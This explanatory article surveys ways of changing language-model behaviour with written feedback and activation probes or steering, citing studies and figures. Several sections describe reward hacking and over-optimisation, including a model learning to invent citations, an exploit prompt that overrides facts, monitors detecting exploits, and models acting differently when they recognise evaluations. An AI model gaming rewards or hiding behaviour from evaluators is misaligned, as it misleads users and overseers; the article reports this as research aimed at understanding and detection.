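# Changing an AI model's behaviour through written feedback and through its internal states

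## What are written feedback and internal inspection, and what could they add to ordinary training?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies turn it into an assistant by training it further, mostly on sample answers and on scores for the answers it produces. Written feedback and internal inspection give the trainer richer information than a score does. Written feedback is a comment in ordinary language about what is right or wrong in an output, written by a person or a model. Internal inspection means examining the numbers the model computes while producing that output. Developers can use either to change what the model does, for a single answer or permanently.

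### Tokens, layers, weights and activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The splits can look odd. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which adjusts it. One part of a layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and another part works on each position separately. The model uses the last layer's list to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred runs.

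A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training sets, and they stay the same whatever the user types. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. It is the model's internal state at that point, and it varies with the prompt. A remark typed into a chat changes the activations but not the weights, so its effect ends with the conversation.

### Ordinary training and an invented citation

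Suppose a user asks an assistant whether afternoon naps help memory. The answer reads well and cites two sources. One is real, but the other is made up, with a plausible author, the name of a real journal and the year 2014. What can a trainer do about this?

The simplest remedy is fine-tuning on examples. Someone writes a good answer, and training adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to each token in that answer, given the tokens before it. This gives the model an answer to imitate, but training doesn't use the bad answer, so nothing marks the fake source as a mistake. Someone who knows the literature on naps also has to write the good answer.

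In preference training, a person compares two whole responses and picks the better one, which gives the model a response to move away from as well as one to move towards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats this negative signal as one of the main differences between preference training and fine-tuning on examples. People can't compare millions of responses by hand, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's choices and give any response a single score.

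Reinforcement learning then puts that number to work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, sets out who does what. The model in training, which the field calls the policy because it amounts to a rule giving each possible response a probability, writes answers. The reward model scores them. A reference model, usually a copy of the policy as it was at the start, supplies a penalty for drifting away. The training procedure looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

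$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The second term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

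The penalty is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every response, and it grows quickly when the policy favours responses that the reference model would almost never write. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point and leaves less room to increase reward. The penalty is meant to preserve the starting model's ability to write competent prose. According to Lambert, it was still the most widely used restraint of its kind in 2026.

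### What the trainer learns from a click, a comment and a probe

Suppose the user clicks thumbs-down on the nap answer. The trainer learns that somebody disliked it, but not whether the problem was the length, the tone or the citation. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a label as a single bit of information per attempt and calls it "unreasonably uninformative". The label also applies to the whole response, so training on it makes the genuine source less likely to appear, along with the fake one. These unintended effects tend to average out over thousands of answers, and reinforcement learning does work with so little information per answer, but it needs many answers and raters who notice the fake sources.

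Now suppose the user instead writes, "The second source does not exist; say when you are unsure." From this the trainer learns where the fault is, what kind it is, and what the assistant should do next time, even on questions unrelated to naps. The weak point is that the commenter can be wrong, and a user who never looked up the source might have written "nicely sourced".

Much of this is lost if the trainer converts the comment into a score. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of two critiques, one calling a response redundant but correct and the other calling a response compact but full of typos. Both may be scored 0.8, which gives the model the same training signal even though one response needs cutting and the other needs proofreading. Similarly, "helpful, but one source is made up" and "well sourced,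 but far too long" might each earn the nap answer 0.6, though only the first concerns honesty. Some comments have no obvious score, such as Luo and colleagues' example of a user who is not sure and suggests trying again. They also point out that praise comes more easily on a simple sum than on a hard programming task, so scores from different tasks are not on the same scale.

How much written feedback adds depends on the task. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, rightly notes that a single number can be enough when training only needs to rank answers correctly. A score that always put honest answers above dishonest ones would eventually stop the model from inventing citations, even if it came without reasons. The case for keeping written feedback is strongest where no such score exists or where each attempt is expensive.

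A probe gives the trainer something different again. It is a small classifier that someone has trained to detect a concept from activations, in this case the concept "this token belongs to something made up". Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes for invented names, dates and citations. In the simplest version the reading at token $i$ is

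$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b).$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the activation at that token, $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of numbers of the same length, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. $\mathbf{w}$ gives a concept direction, which is a direction in the space of activations along which the concept varies. The further an activation lies along this direction, the higher the reading.

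The probe's readings might be about 0.06 across the genuine source and 0.93 at the "2014" of the fake one. Like the comment, these readings point the trainer to a specific place in the text, and they are available while the assistant is still writing, before anyone has checked a library catalogue. The trainer does not learn from them why that place is a problem or what the assistant should have written instead. The readings also depend on human or machine judgement, because a person or a model had to label many real and invented citations to build the probe.

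### Four cases

Written feedback and internal states can each change a model's behaviour either at run time, without changing its weights, or in training, by changing them, which gives four cases.

| | At run time | In training |
|---|---|---|
| **Words** | Show the assistant the comment and ask for a new answer | Use the comment to adjust the weights, so that later answers improve without it |
| **Internal states** | Watch the probe and halt a doubtful answer, or edit the activations directly | Use probe readings as part of the reward, or edit activations while the weights are changing |

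*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that use written feedback, makes the same distinction for such feedback. A comment given at run time redirects one episode and leaves the model unchanged, whereas a comment used in training alters every later interaction. The distinction is a little blurred in practice, because a developer can save a comment in a memory file or a standing instruction, where it persists beyond the conversation without changing the model's weights. Training methods range from those that keep the full text of a critique to those that reduce it to a number.

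The usual way to edit activations is steering, which means adding a multiple of a concept direction to them in order to change the model's behaviour. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation and $\mathbf{v}$ the direction, the model continues with $\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$, where the engineer chooses $\alpha$. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains that an edit at one layer carries forward to all the later ones, because each layer adds its own result to the list it receives and does not overwrite it. In the running example, an engineer might add a direction associated with expressing doubt just as the assistant starts on its references.

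### Why anyone expects these routes to help

The hope behind written feedback is that it can give reasons, and that a reason applies to more than the answer that prompted it. "Say when you are unsure" applies to legal cases and drug doses as well as naps. Song and colleagues observe that users, annotators and automated judges write comments all the time, and a comment takes less work to write than a complete example answer. Language models have also learned from a great deal of text in which people criticise and correct each other, so they can use a complaint without special machinery. That readiness is also a hazard, because models may learn to follow critiques indiscriminately, including wrong ones, as Tayal and colleagues warn.

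Inspecting a model's internal states might reveal what its outputs hide. For example, two assistants might both stop inventing citations in the trainer's tests. One now gives a source only when it has reliable information about it, while the other leaves sources out whenever a question looks like a test and still invents them for real users. Their test answers are identical, so a trainer commenting on those answers could only praise them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, bases much of its case for internal inspection on such situations, noting that the same behaviour can come from very different computations and that some models change their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026), which presents a way of translating activations into English, describes its aim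 as finding "things the model knows but doesn't say", but adds that the translations can be wrong.

A high probe reading shows that someone can extract a piece of information from the activations, but Barez and colleagues stress that it does not show that the model uses that information. So a reading of 0.93 at the fake date would not prove that the assistant in any sense knew the source was fake and gave it anyway. To get closer to proving that, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the citation changes. Outsiders who use a commercial model through a chat window can write comments, as anyone can, but they usually cannot see its activations.

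### When the score goes up and the answers get worse

Both routes inherit a problem from ordinary training. The trainer wants a quality such as "useful and honest answers" but cannot measure it at the scale training needs, so they train on a proxy reward, a score that is easier to compute. Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used the term for reward models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls it an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

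To illustrate the mechanism, suppose the assistant can give only three kinds of answer to the nap question, and the proxy is a reward model that scores answers higher when they include references but never checks those references.

- A vague answer without sources has a true quality of 4 out of 10, and the proxy gives it 3.
- An answer with genuine sources has a true quality of 8, and the proxy gives it 7.
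- An answer with impressive invented sources has a true quality of 0, and the proxy gives it 9.

Before training, the assistant gives these answers 60, 38 and 2 per cent of the time. Under the best policy for the objective above, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its proxy score, and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Lowering $\beta$ corresponds to training harder against the proxy.

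| | Vague | Genuine sources | Invented sources | Drift (KL) | Average proxy | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| $\beta = 2.5$ | 22% | 70% | 8% | 0.3 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 2% | 71% | 27% | 1.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0% | 26% | 74% | 2.6 | 8.5 | 2.1 |

At first the training does what the trainer wanted, because most of the gain comes from sourced answers replacing vague ones. Once the vague answers have nearly gone, the model can raise its score only by inventing more. Someone watching only the proxy column would see steady improvement, even as the model became much worse than it was before training. The KL penalty helps by penalizing the drift, but the formula doesn't determine the right $\beta$. To choose it, the trainer needs some independent check of true quality.

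Over-optimisation differs from over-fitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert explains that an over-optimised model has become better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, and the fault lies in what the proxy measures. But an imperfect proxy does not always lead to a collapse. Wahi notes that if it gave every answer two marks too many, the ranking would still be right and training on it would do no harm. In the table, nearly all the damage comes from the single score of 9 for invented sources.

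Written feedback can produce that 9 again. If the trainer rewards answers that a commenting model praises, and the commenter does not look up references, the assistant earns more reward by making its invented citations more convincing. This can happen even when the weights stay fixed. Wahi points out that picking the best-scoring of many candidate answers, or repeatedly rewriting a standing prompt to raise a score, can exploit the same blind spot. If the reward includes a probe's reading, the assistant can lower that reading either by no longer inventing citations or by inventing ones the probe fails to detect, and the reading alone does not show which has happened.

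## Can a written comment change a model's answers without retraining it?

A comment can change the next answer because the software adds it to the text that the model continues. When the user complains about the made-up source in the nap answer, the software runs the model again on the question, the first answer and the complaint together. After $k$ rounds the model draws its new answer from

$$y_{k+1} \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid x, y_1, c_1, \ldots, y_k, c_k),$$

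where $x$ is the question, $y_i$ the $i$-th answer and $c_i$ the comment on it. The loop of answer, critique and revision ends when an answer passes some check or the budget runs out.

A model's second answer is sometimes better by luck, not because a comment helped. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, separated the effect of comments from that of extra attempts. They gave open-weight models, which anyone can download, up to ten attempts at each problem, with no comments, comments by the model itself, or comments by another model. A program checked each answer and ended the run at the first correct one, so the figures below are the percentages of problems solved within ten attempts.

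| | Retry without comments | Model's own comments | Best outside commenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 43.9 | 48.6 | 60.5 |
| Competitive programming | 52.8 | 57.0 | 68.7 |
| Linguistic puzzles | 12.0 | 12.6 | 21.6 |
| Grid puzzles | 18.2 | 26.9 | 33.2 |

Much of the apparent gain from self-criticism therefore comes from trying again. Outside comments add more, although the last column somewhat overstates their effect because the researchers picked, for each model, the commenter that had helped it most. The second attempt alone brought between 31 and 58 per cent of the total improvement.

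### Where the comment comes from

Self-Refine, a method from 2023, popularised the simplest form of the loop, in which one model answers, criticises its answer and rewrites it. Its weakness is that the model has the same blind spots when it criticises as when it writes. If it has learned to associate a researcher with an article that doesn't exist, it will probably miss the error when it checks the citation. Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction deteriorates in such cases, especially in smaller models, and that a separately trained critic does better. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* that reasoning models already criticise and revise their work in the text they write before answering.

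A tool can supply what the model lacks. A coding assistant can run its program and read the error message, and the nap assistant could search a library catalogue. This works only where there is something to check against, and Tayal and colleagues warn that a model may receive an accurate error report and still blame the wrong cause. Small models can even get worse. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports on six of them working as agents, which use tools by writing commands, or calls. Once a failed call and its error message were in the transcript, the models wrote exactly the same call again on 19 per cent of items, up from 0 per cent before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the failed call there to copy, and the content of the error message made little difference.

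When the commenter is another model, its ability matters, but the better problem-solver does not always give the better comments. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), GPT-5 reached 74.5 per cent on a hard mathematics test with comments from the weaker GPT-5 mini, and 82.8 per cent when it learned only whether its answers were right. On easier material, comments worked slightly better than right-or-wrong feedback alone. When Cupiał and colleagues compared pairs of commenters, the one that was worse at solving the problems gave the more useful comments in 29 to 41 per cent of cases.

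Only users know what they wanted. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions that models made with and without seeing the user's complaint. On naturalistic data, a large model fixed the problem in 89 per cent of cases with the complaint and 70 per cent without it, and a small model did so in 53 per cent with it and 26 per cent without it. The test measures whether the revision fixed what the user had complained about, which favours the model that saw the complaint but is also what a user would care about. Getting high-quality feedback is a harder problem, and participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) rarely gave it. Some passed on answers almost unchecked when a deadline was near, and others gave up because their corrections hadn't brought the assistant back to the task.

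The comment can also be a stored note. Reflexion, another method from 2023, had a model write down why an attempt had failed, then added the note to the prompt for the next attempt. It solved 91 per cent of a standard set of programming exercises. Later systems replaced the raw notes with something more reusable. Tayal and colleagues describe ExpeL, which extracts rules by comparing successes with failures, and Voyager, which saves working pieces of code as skills. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) observe in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* that commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now rely heavily on files of memories and skills. A bad note misleads the model on every later task that uses it, and an attacker can plant one.

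### Rewriting the standing instructions

Reflective prompt optimisation applies the same idea to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every user's question. A language model reads a batch of failures, with comments on them, and rewrites the instructions to prevent similar ones. *GEPA* (2025), by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, describes one such method.

1. GEPA starts a pool of candidate prompts with one plain prompt.
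2. It picks a candidate from the pool and runs the model with it on a few training tasks, keeping the reasoning, tool calls and answers.
3. An evaluator returns a score for each attempt together with text, such as a compiler's error message or a list of unmet requirements. People can write this text too.
4. A language model reads all of this and proposes a revised prompt.
5. If the revision scores higher on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a separate validation set and adds it to the pool.

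GEPA picks each prompt to revise at random from those that score highest on at least one validation task, with better odds for those that score highest on many. This lets it develop an unusual but promising prompt even when another has a higher average score. At the end, it keeps the prompt with the best average validation score.

One of the prompts began as a one-line instruction to write a search query from a question and a summary of the first document found. The final version fills most of a page and tells the model to look for what the first document left out. For example, if that document gives the population of a small parish but the question concerns the whole region, the model should search for the region.

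*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) uses a simpler loop. It keeps the best text so far and has a model propose an improved version. An evaluator says which of the two is better and why, and the loop adds the reason to a history whichever version wins. The model uses the whole history to write its next proposal.

The table compares both methods with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a model's weights using only scores. All results are percentage scores for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

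| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Feedback Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 60.0 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 60.0 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 38.8 |
| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 90.9 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | not tested |
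| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | not tested |

GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task and GEPA between about 1,800 and 7,100. The largest gains were on tasks where the model needed to learn a procedure, such as what to search for next. Reinforcement learning did better on competition mathematics, where a page of advice probably can't replace practice. GEPA also raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial model, from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2, a leading earlier optimiser, raised it to 58.7. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0, so a lot of their advice was about the task rather than specific to Qwen3-8B.

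These figures don't show that comments beat scores in general. Part of GEPA's advantage comes from how it searches for prompts. When Agrawal and colleagues had it always revise the leading prompt, with everything else unchanged, its average gain on four tasks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1. GRPO also barely changed the HotpotQA score, which suggests it was a weak baseline on that task. On other tasks, Biddulph and Carroll found that GEPA tended to earn less reward than reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model runs. But except in their experiments with a trained teacher model, they gave GEPA only scores, without the written comments it can use.

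The molecule experiments by Lee and colleagues isolate the value of the comments better. Feedback Descent edited molecules, written as strings of characters, to improve a score that combined simulated binding to a protein with an estimate of how drug-like the molecule was. Its average score over six proteins was 9.91 with the comments and 8.17 when it was told only whether a molecule was better or worse. When the comments were shuffled between molecules, it scored 7.81, which was lower than the 8.13 from sampling without any feedback. REINVENT, a reinforcement-learning method built for molecules, scored 8.90 and needed on average 3.8 times as many simulations, according to Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*.

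So the content of the comments mattered a great deal. But the comments included chemical measurements and comparisons with known compounds, which the bare verdict left out, so the experiment mostly shows the value of giving the model more information, which text is a convenient way to provide. The score also comes from a simulation, and a molecule that scores well may still fail as a drug.

### Making learned exploits readable

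Prompt optimisation can lead to reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in a way the designers did not intend, as with the invented references that earned a 9 in the previous section. The trick should then be written in English in the prompt, whereas after reinforcement learning it is stored in billions of weights.

Biddulph and Carroll tested this on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and models earned reward by following it. In the second, simulated users asked about delusional ideas, and models earned more reward for agreeing with users whose history showed they trusted AI uncritically. In the third, models had to write a chain of words linked by common phrases and then criticise their own answer. An automated grader read the criticism too, so a model could score higher by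 leaving it out.

The researchers optimised prompts for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, and separately trained copies of it with reinforcement learning. A monitoring model then looked for the exploit in either the prompt or the trained copy's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Among models that used the exploit often, the monitor found it more consistently in the prompts than in the chains of thought. One prompt contained an instruction to choose any option marked with a black square, followed by "This rule overrides all facts, logic, and Question text." With that prompt, the model followed the hint on every hinted question. It earned a reward of 0.89 but scored 0.39 on the measure the researchers cared about.

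When an exploit is written out in a readable prompt, someone can delete it. After a language model cut only the passages containing the exploit, hacking fell and the true score rose, though the flawed reward fell somewhat. However, the researchers had told the language model which exploit to look for, which a developer won't always know. The researchers also found ways to make the prompts easier to inspect. Trimming unhelpful instructions shortened one prompt from 742 characters to 208, while its reward fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. In some runs, they gave the prompt-writing model answers from a model copy trained with reinforcement learning, so that the prompt would describe what the training had taught.

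The comparison favours prompts in one respect, because the researchers chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning, and monitoring the reasoning works worst on these. They don't expect prompts to have the same advantage for elaborate programming tricks. In most runs, they also explicitly asked the prompt-writing model to look for exploits, because it seemed reluctant to suggest them. A habit the model already had might not appear in the prompt at all.

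Readable instructions can also have effects that are hard to predict from reading them. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for instructions that would lower a score. They found a prompt that a reviewer would probably have called silly and harmless, with added remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. It cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025 from 76 per cent to 10 per cent, mostly because the model began ending its replies with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of the number.

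### When a correct comment changes nothing

Everything so far assumes that the model acts on the feedback it receives. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption under near-ideal conditions in *Feedback Friction* (2025). The commenter had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. It explained the mistake without revealing the answer, and a filter masked the answer if a comment included it. The model being tested then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the comments on them in view. The nine tasks ranged from trivia to multiplication, and the five models were three from Meta's Llama family and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 with and without extended reasoning.

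Better comments did help. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3 per cent with explanations from GPT-4.1 mini, 26.7 points more than when it heard only that it was wrong. But progress usually slowed after two to four rounds. On the same problems even the best models stopped 15 to 25 per cent short of the ceiling, which is the accuracy of a model that made full use of every comment. When the researchers sorted Claude 3.7's remaining failures on four of the tasks, between 62.8 and 100 per cent were cases where the comment was sound and the model had failed to use it. (The 100 per cent for AIME rests on few cases, since the test has only 30 problems.)

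The cause is still unclear. The researchers found no link with the model's confidence, how familiar the subject was, or the number of reasoning steps, and different models got stuck on different questions. Making the output more random hardly helped. Throwing out answers that had already failed helped more, but the gap remained.

Stronger models have reduced the problem but not removed it. Klissarov and colleagues found that GPT-5 made better use of comments than Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet both left many hard problems unsolved after several rounds with a commenter who had the solution. In one of their transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash receives a precise correction to a differential equation and repeats its wrong answer. After a second correction, it gives the same answer without any reasoning. More detailed feedback doesn't always help more. In the planning tests of *On the Limits of Innate Planning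 in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking scored 68 per cent, the best result of any model, with feedback that suggested what to do. With a different style of prompt, its results fell steadily as the feedback became more informative.

The model that receives the comments seems to matter more than the one that writes them. Across all the pairings that Cupiał and colleagues tried, the receiving model accounted for 77 to 97 per cent of the variation in improvement and the commenting model for 1 to 12 per cent. Their thirteen models were all open-weight, and the most advanced model that Klissarov and colleagues tested was GPT-5. These results may therefore understate how well the leading models of late 2026 can use comments.

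Training can at least improve how well a model uses written comments. Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash with reinforcement learning on dialogues in which a teacher commented on its mathematics. Its average score on three other kinds of problem, again with a teacher, rose from 31.9 to 38.9 per cent, while ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers brought no improvement. This training does change the weights, but it teaches the model to use comments in general. The researchers worry that it could also encourage sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

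### When a wrong comment changes the answer

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes chemistry models that were given verdicts on their answers, whether or not those verdicts were true. When told they were wrong, the models changed 22 to 32 per cent of their correct answers and corrected only about 6 per cent of their incorrect ones. Some answers would have changed on any second attempt, but overall accuracy also fell, and it fell most after preference training. The models responded to the criticism by changing answers when they should have checked them.

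It is easy to make a model resist wrong corrections, but it then resists good ones too. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) finds this trade-off across 23 models that saw other participants' answers. The one exception was having the model reason first on questions whose answers it could work out. This raised resistance to wrong input by 7.2 points and openness to right input by 9.6. On questions of pure recall, reasoning made no clear difference to either.

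Citations depend on recall, because reasoning can't establish whether a journal published a certain article in 2014. If a user mistakenly objects to a genuine source, the assistant may well apologise and delete it, unless it can look the article up.

### How long the change lasts

A comment's effect lasts no longer than the conversation, and it can fade sooner. In the long dialogues of *In-Place Feedback* (2025), models kept what was already right but applied fewer and fewer new corrections, with the sharpest drop between the fifth and ninth turns. Editing the faulty passage directly and letting the model continue from there worked better, probably because this removed the old mistake from the text.

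A memory file or an optimised system prompt can carry the lesson into later conversations, but each lesson takes up space, and Biddulph and Carroll point out that a single prompt can hold only a limited amount. The model returns to its old behaviour when it is run without that text.

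## How is a written comment turned into a lasting change in the model?

For a comment to keep affecting the model after it is gone from the prompt, training has to store its lesson in the weights. Training works by raising or lowering the probability of particular tokens, but a comment such as "The second source does not exist; say when you are unsure" does not specify which parts of the answer should become more or less likely, or by how much. Most methods use a language model to work this out, often the one being trained, because such models can already follow a comment in their prompt.

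### Training on the corrected answer

The simplest method uses the comment to get a better answer and then discards it. Scheurer and colleagues developed this approach, Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), between 2022 and 2024. A person comments on an answer. The model reads the question, its answer and the comment, and writes several revisions. The procedure picks the revision that best takes up the comment and fine-tunes the model to give it in reply to the question alone, which means maximising

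$$\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)],$$

where $x$ is the question, $y'$ the chosen revision and $\theta$ the weights. For the nap question, $y'$ might be a version that cites the genuine source and admits to being unsure of any other.

In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues used only 100 human-written comments to bring a GPT-3 model to roughly human level at summarising. The same group later applied ILF to short programming exercises, where people's comments raised the first-attempt success rate of CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion weights, by about ten percentage points.

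The formula contains neither the comment nor the faulty answer, so ILF shares the main weakness of ordinary fine-tuning on examples, though nobody has to write the good answer by hand. Tayal and colleagues identify this omission as the main difference between the early studies and later ones, which keep the critique in the training text. ILF also makes no use of failed revisions. Song and colleagues show that this kind of training amounts to giving each successful revision a weight of one and each failed revision a weight of zero. In their experiments, it did worse than training that used both.

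### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

A trainer can also keep the bad answer and label it with the comment it received. The model then learns to produce each answer from the question and comment together. At run time, the software puts a favourable comment before the question, and the model writes an answer to match. Training on bad answers does little harm because the model learns to give them when the prompt describes them. Inoculation prompting relies on the same separation.

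Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, call their version ALT. It minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c) \;+\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)\big) \;-\; \alpha\, H(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)),$$

where $c$ is the comment and $\pi_0$ the starting model. The first term rewards reproducing each answer after its comment, the second penalises drift, and the third favours variety, which $H$ measures. After each round the model writes new answers with the best comment in its prompt, a feedback provider labels them afresh, and training continues.

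No person wrote any of ALT's comments, and most were fixed phrases. To make GPT2-large less toxic, the researchers converted the scores of an automatic toxicity rater into five labels, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". The worst of 25 continuations then had an average toxicity of 0.082. Quark, a closely related method that marks the levels with new tokens, scored 0.148, so naming the levels with words the model had already learned helped. The paper also reports much lower toxicity than with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, but that comparison is less reliable because PPO's figure of 0.218 came from earlier work with an older version of the toxicity rater. Quark's score fell from 0.196 to 0.148 when the researchers rated it again.

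GPT-4 judged ALT's summaries to be as good as PPO's when ALT was trained with labels from "Horrible" to "Excellent", and ALT needed only about 19,000 training prompts compared with PPO's 116,000. When GPT-3.5 wrote free-form comments on each summary instead, the trained model did no better than the one it started from. Abadal Lloret and colleagues found contradictory comments on the same summary and suspect that these caused the failure. In a dialogue test where GPT-3.5 only chose among four labels, training on its feedback halved the harmful replies.

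Luo and colleagues got free comments to work a year later, with the stronger GPT-5-nano writing them. They call the trained model a feedback-conditional policy, and a short derivation shows what it learns. The old model writes answer $y$, and the commenter responds with $c$, with joint probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, y)$. Dividing by the total probability of that comment gives the probability of the answer once the comment is known:

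$$P(y \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y')}.$$

The denominator is the same for every answer, so

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y).$$

Conditioning on a comment multiplies each answer's old probability by how likely that answer was to draw the comment. A model can't sample from the resulting distribution directly, because it writes token by token and the commenter only responds to finished answers. But ordinary fine-tuning on answers with their comments in front, which maximises $\mathbb{E}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)$, has exactly this distribution as its optimum. This step doesn't require anyone to sort the comments into good and bad.

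We can apply the formula to the three invented answers about naps from the discussion of over-optimisation. The desired comment is "accurate and well sourced", and we compare a commenter who looks up references with one who never does.

| | Old probability | Chance of praise, careful commenter | New probability | Chance of praise, careless commenter | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 60% | 10% | 16% | 10% | 16% |
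| Genuine sources | 38% | 80% | 83% | 80% | 79% |
| Invented sources | 2% | 5% | 0.3% | 95% | 5% |

With the careless commenter, invented sources become more common, and each further round of training applies the same factors again. After ten rounds, about 23 per cent of answers would contain invented sources. Training on scores has the same weakness for the same reason, since the formula solves the KL-penalised reward problem with $\log p(c \mid x, y)$ as the reward, as Luo and colleagues show.

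In the experiments, training on comments worked about as well as training on numerical scores. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, averaged 27.0 per cent on five mathematics tests before training and 28.8 per cent after training on a fixed batch of commented answers. It reached 38.7 per cent after an online stage, in which it answered with praise in its prompt, received new comments from GPT-5-nano and trained on them. GRPO, using numerical scores from GPT-5-nano, reached 38.4 per cent. Results were 2.5 points lower when GPT-5-nano wrote comments in the style of casual users rather than professional reviewers. The model had learned to follow the comment in its prompt. On one of the tests, it solved 68.5 per cent of problems after a fully positive comment and 17.1 per cent after a fully negative one.

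The set-up involves some scoring, although the paper presents the method as free of scores. The researchers chose one correct and one incorrect answer per problem for the fixed batch, and they used GPT-5-nano's numerical scores to pick the favourable comments. The trained model still needs one of those comments in its prompt.

### Attaching the comment to the words it is about

The comment "The second source does not exist" is about roughly twenty tokens of the nap answer. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this link between a comment and specific tokens to give different parts of an answer different rewards.

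1. GPT-4o reads an answer, reasons about its quality, writes a critique, and lists the good and the poor passages that the critique supports.
2. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, trains on these examples until it can write critiques and lists of its own.
3. During reinforcement learning, this smaller model reviews each new answer. Every token in a good passage gets a reward $\delta_t$ of +1, every token in a poor passage gets −1, and the rest get 0.
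4. The policy's weights move in the direction

$$\sum_t \delta_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which makes the tokens in good passages more likely and those in poor passages less likely. In practice a version of PPO does this, with a KL penalty and some smoothing of rewards over neighbouring tokens.

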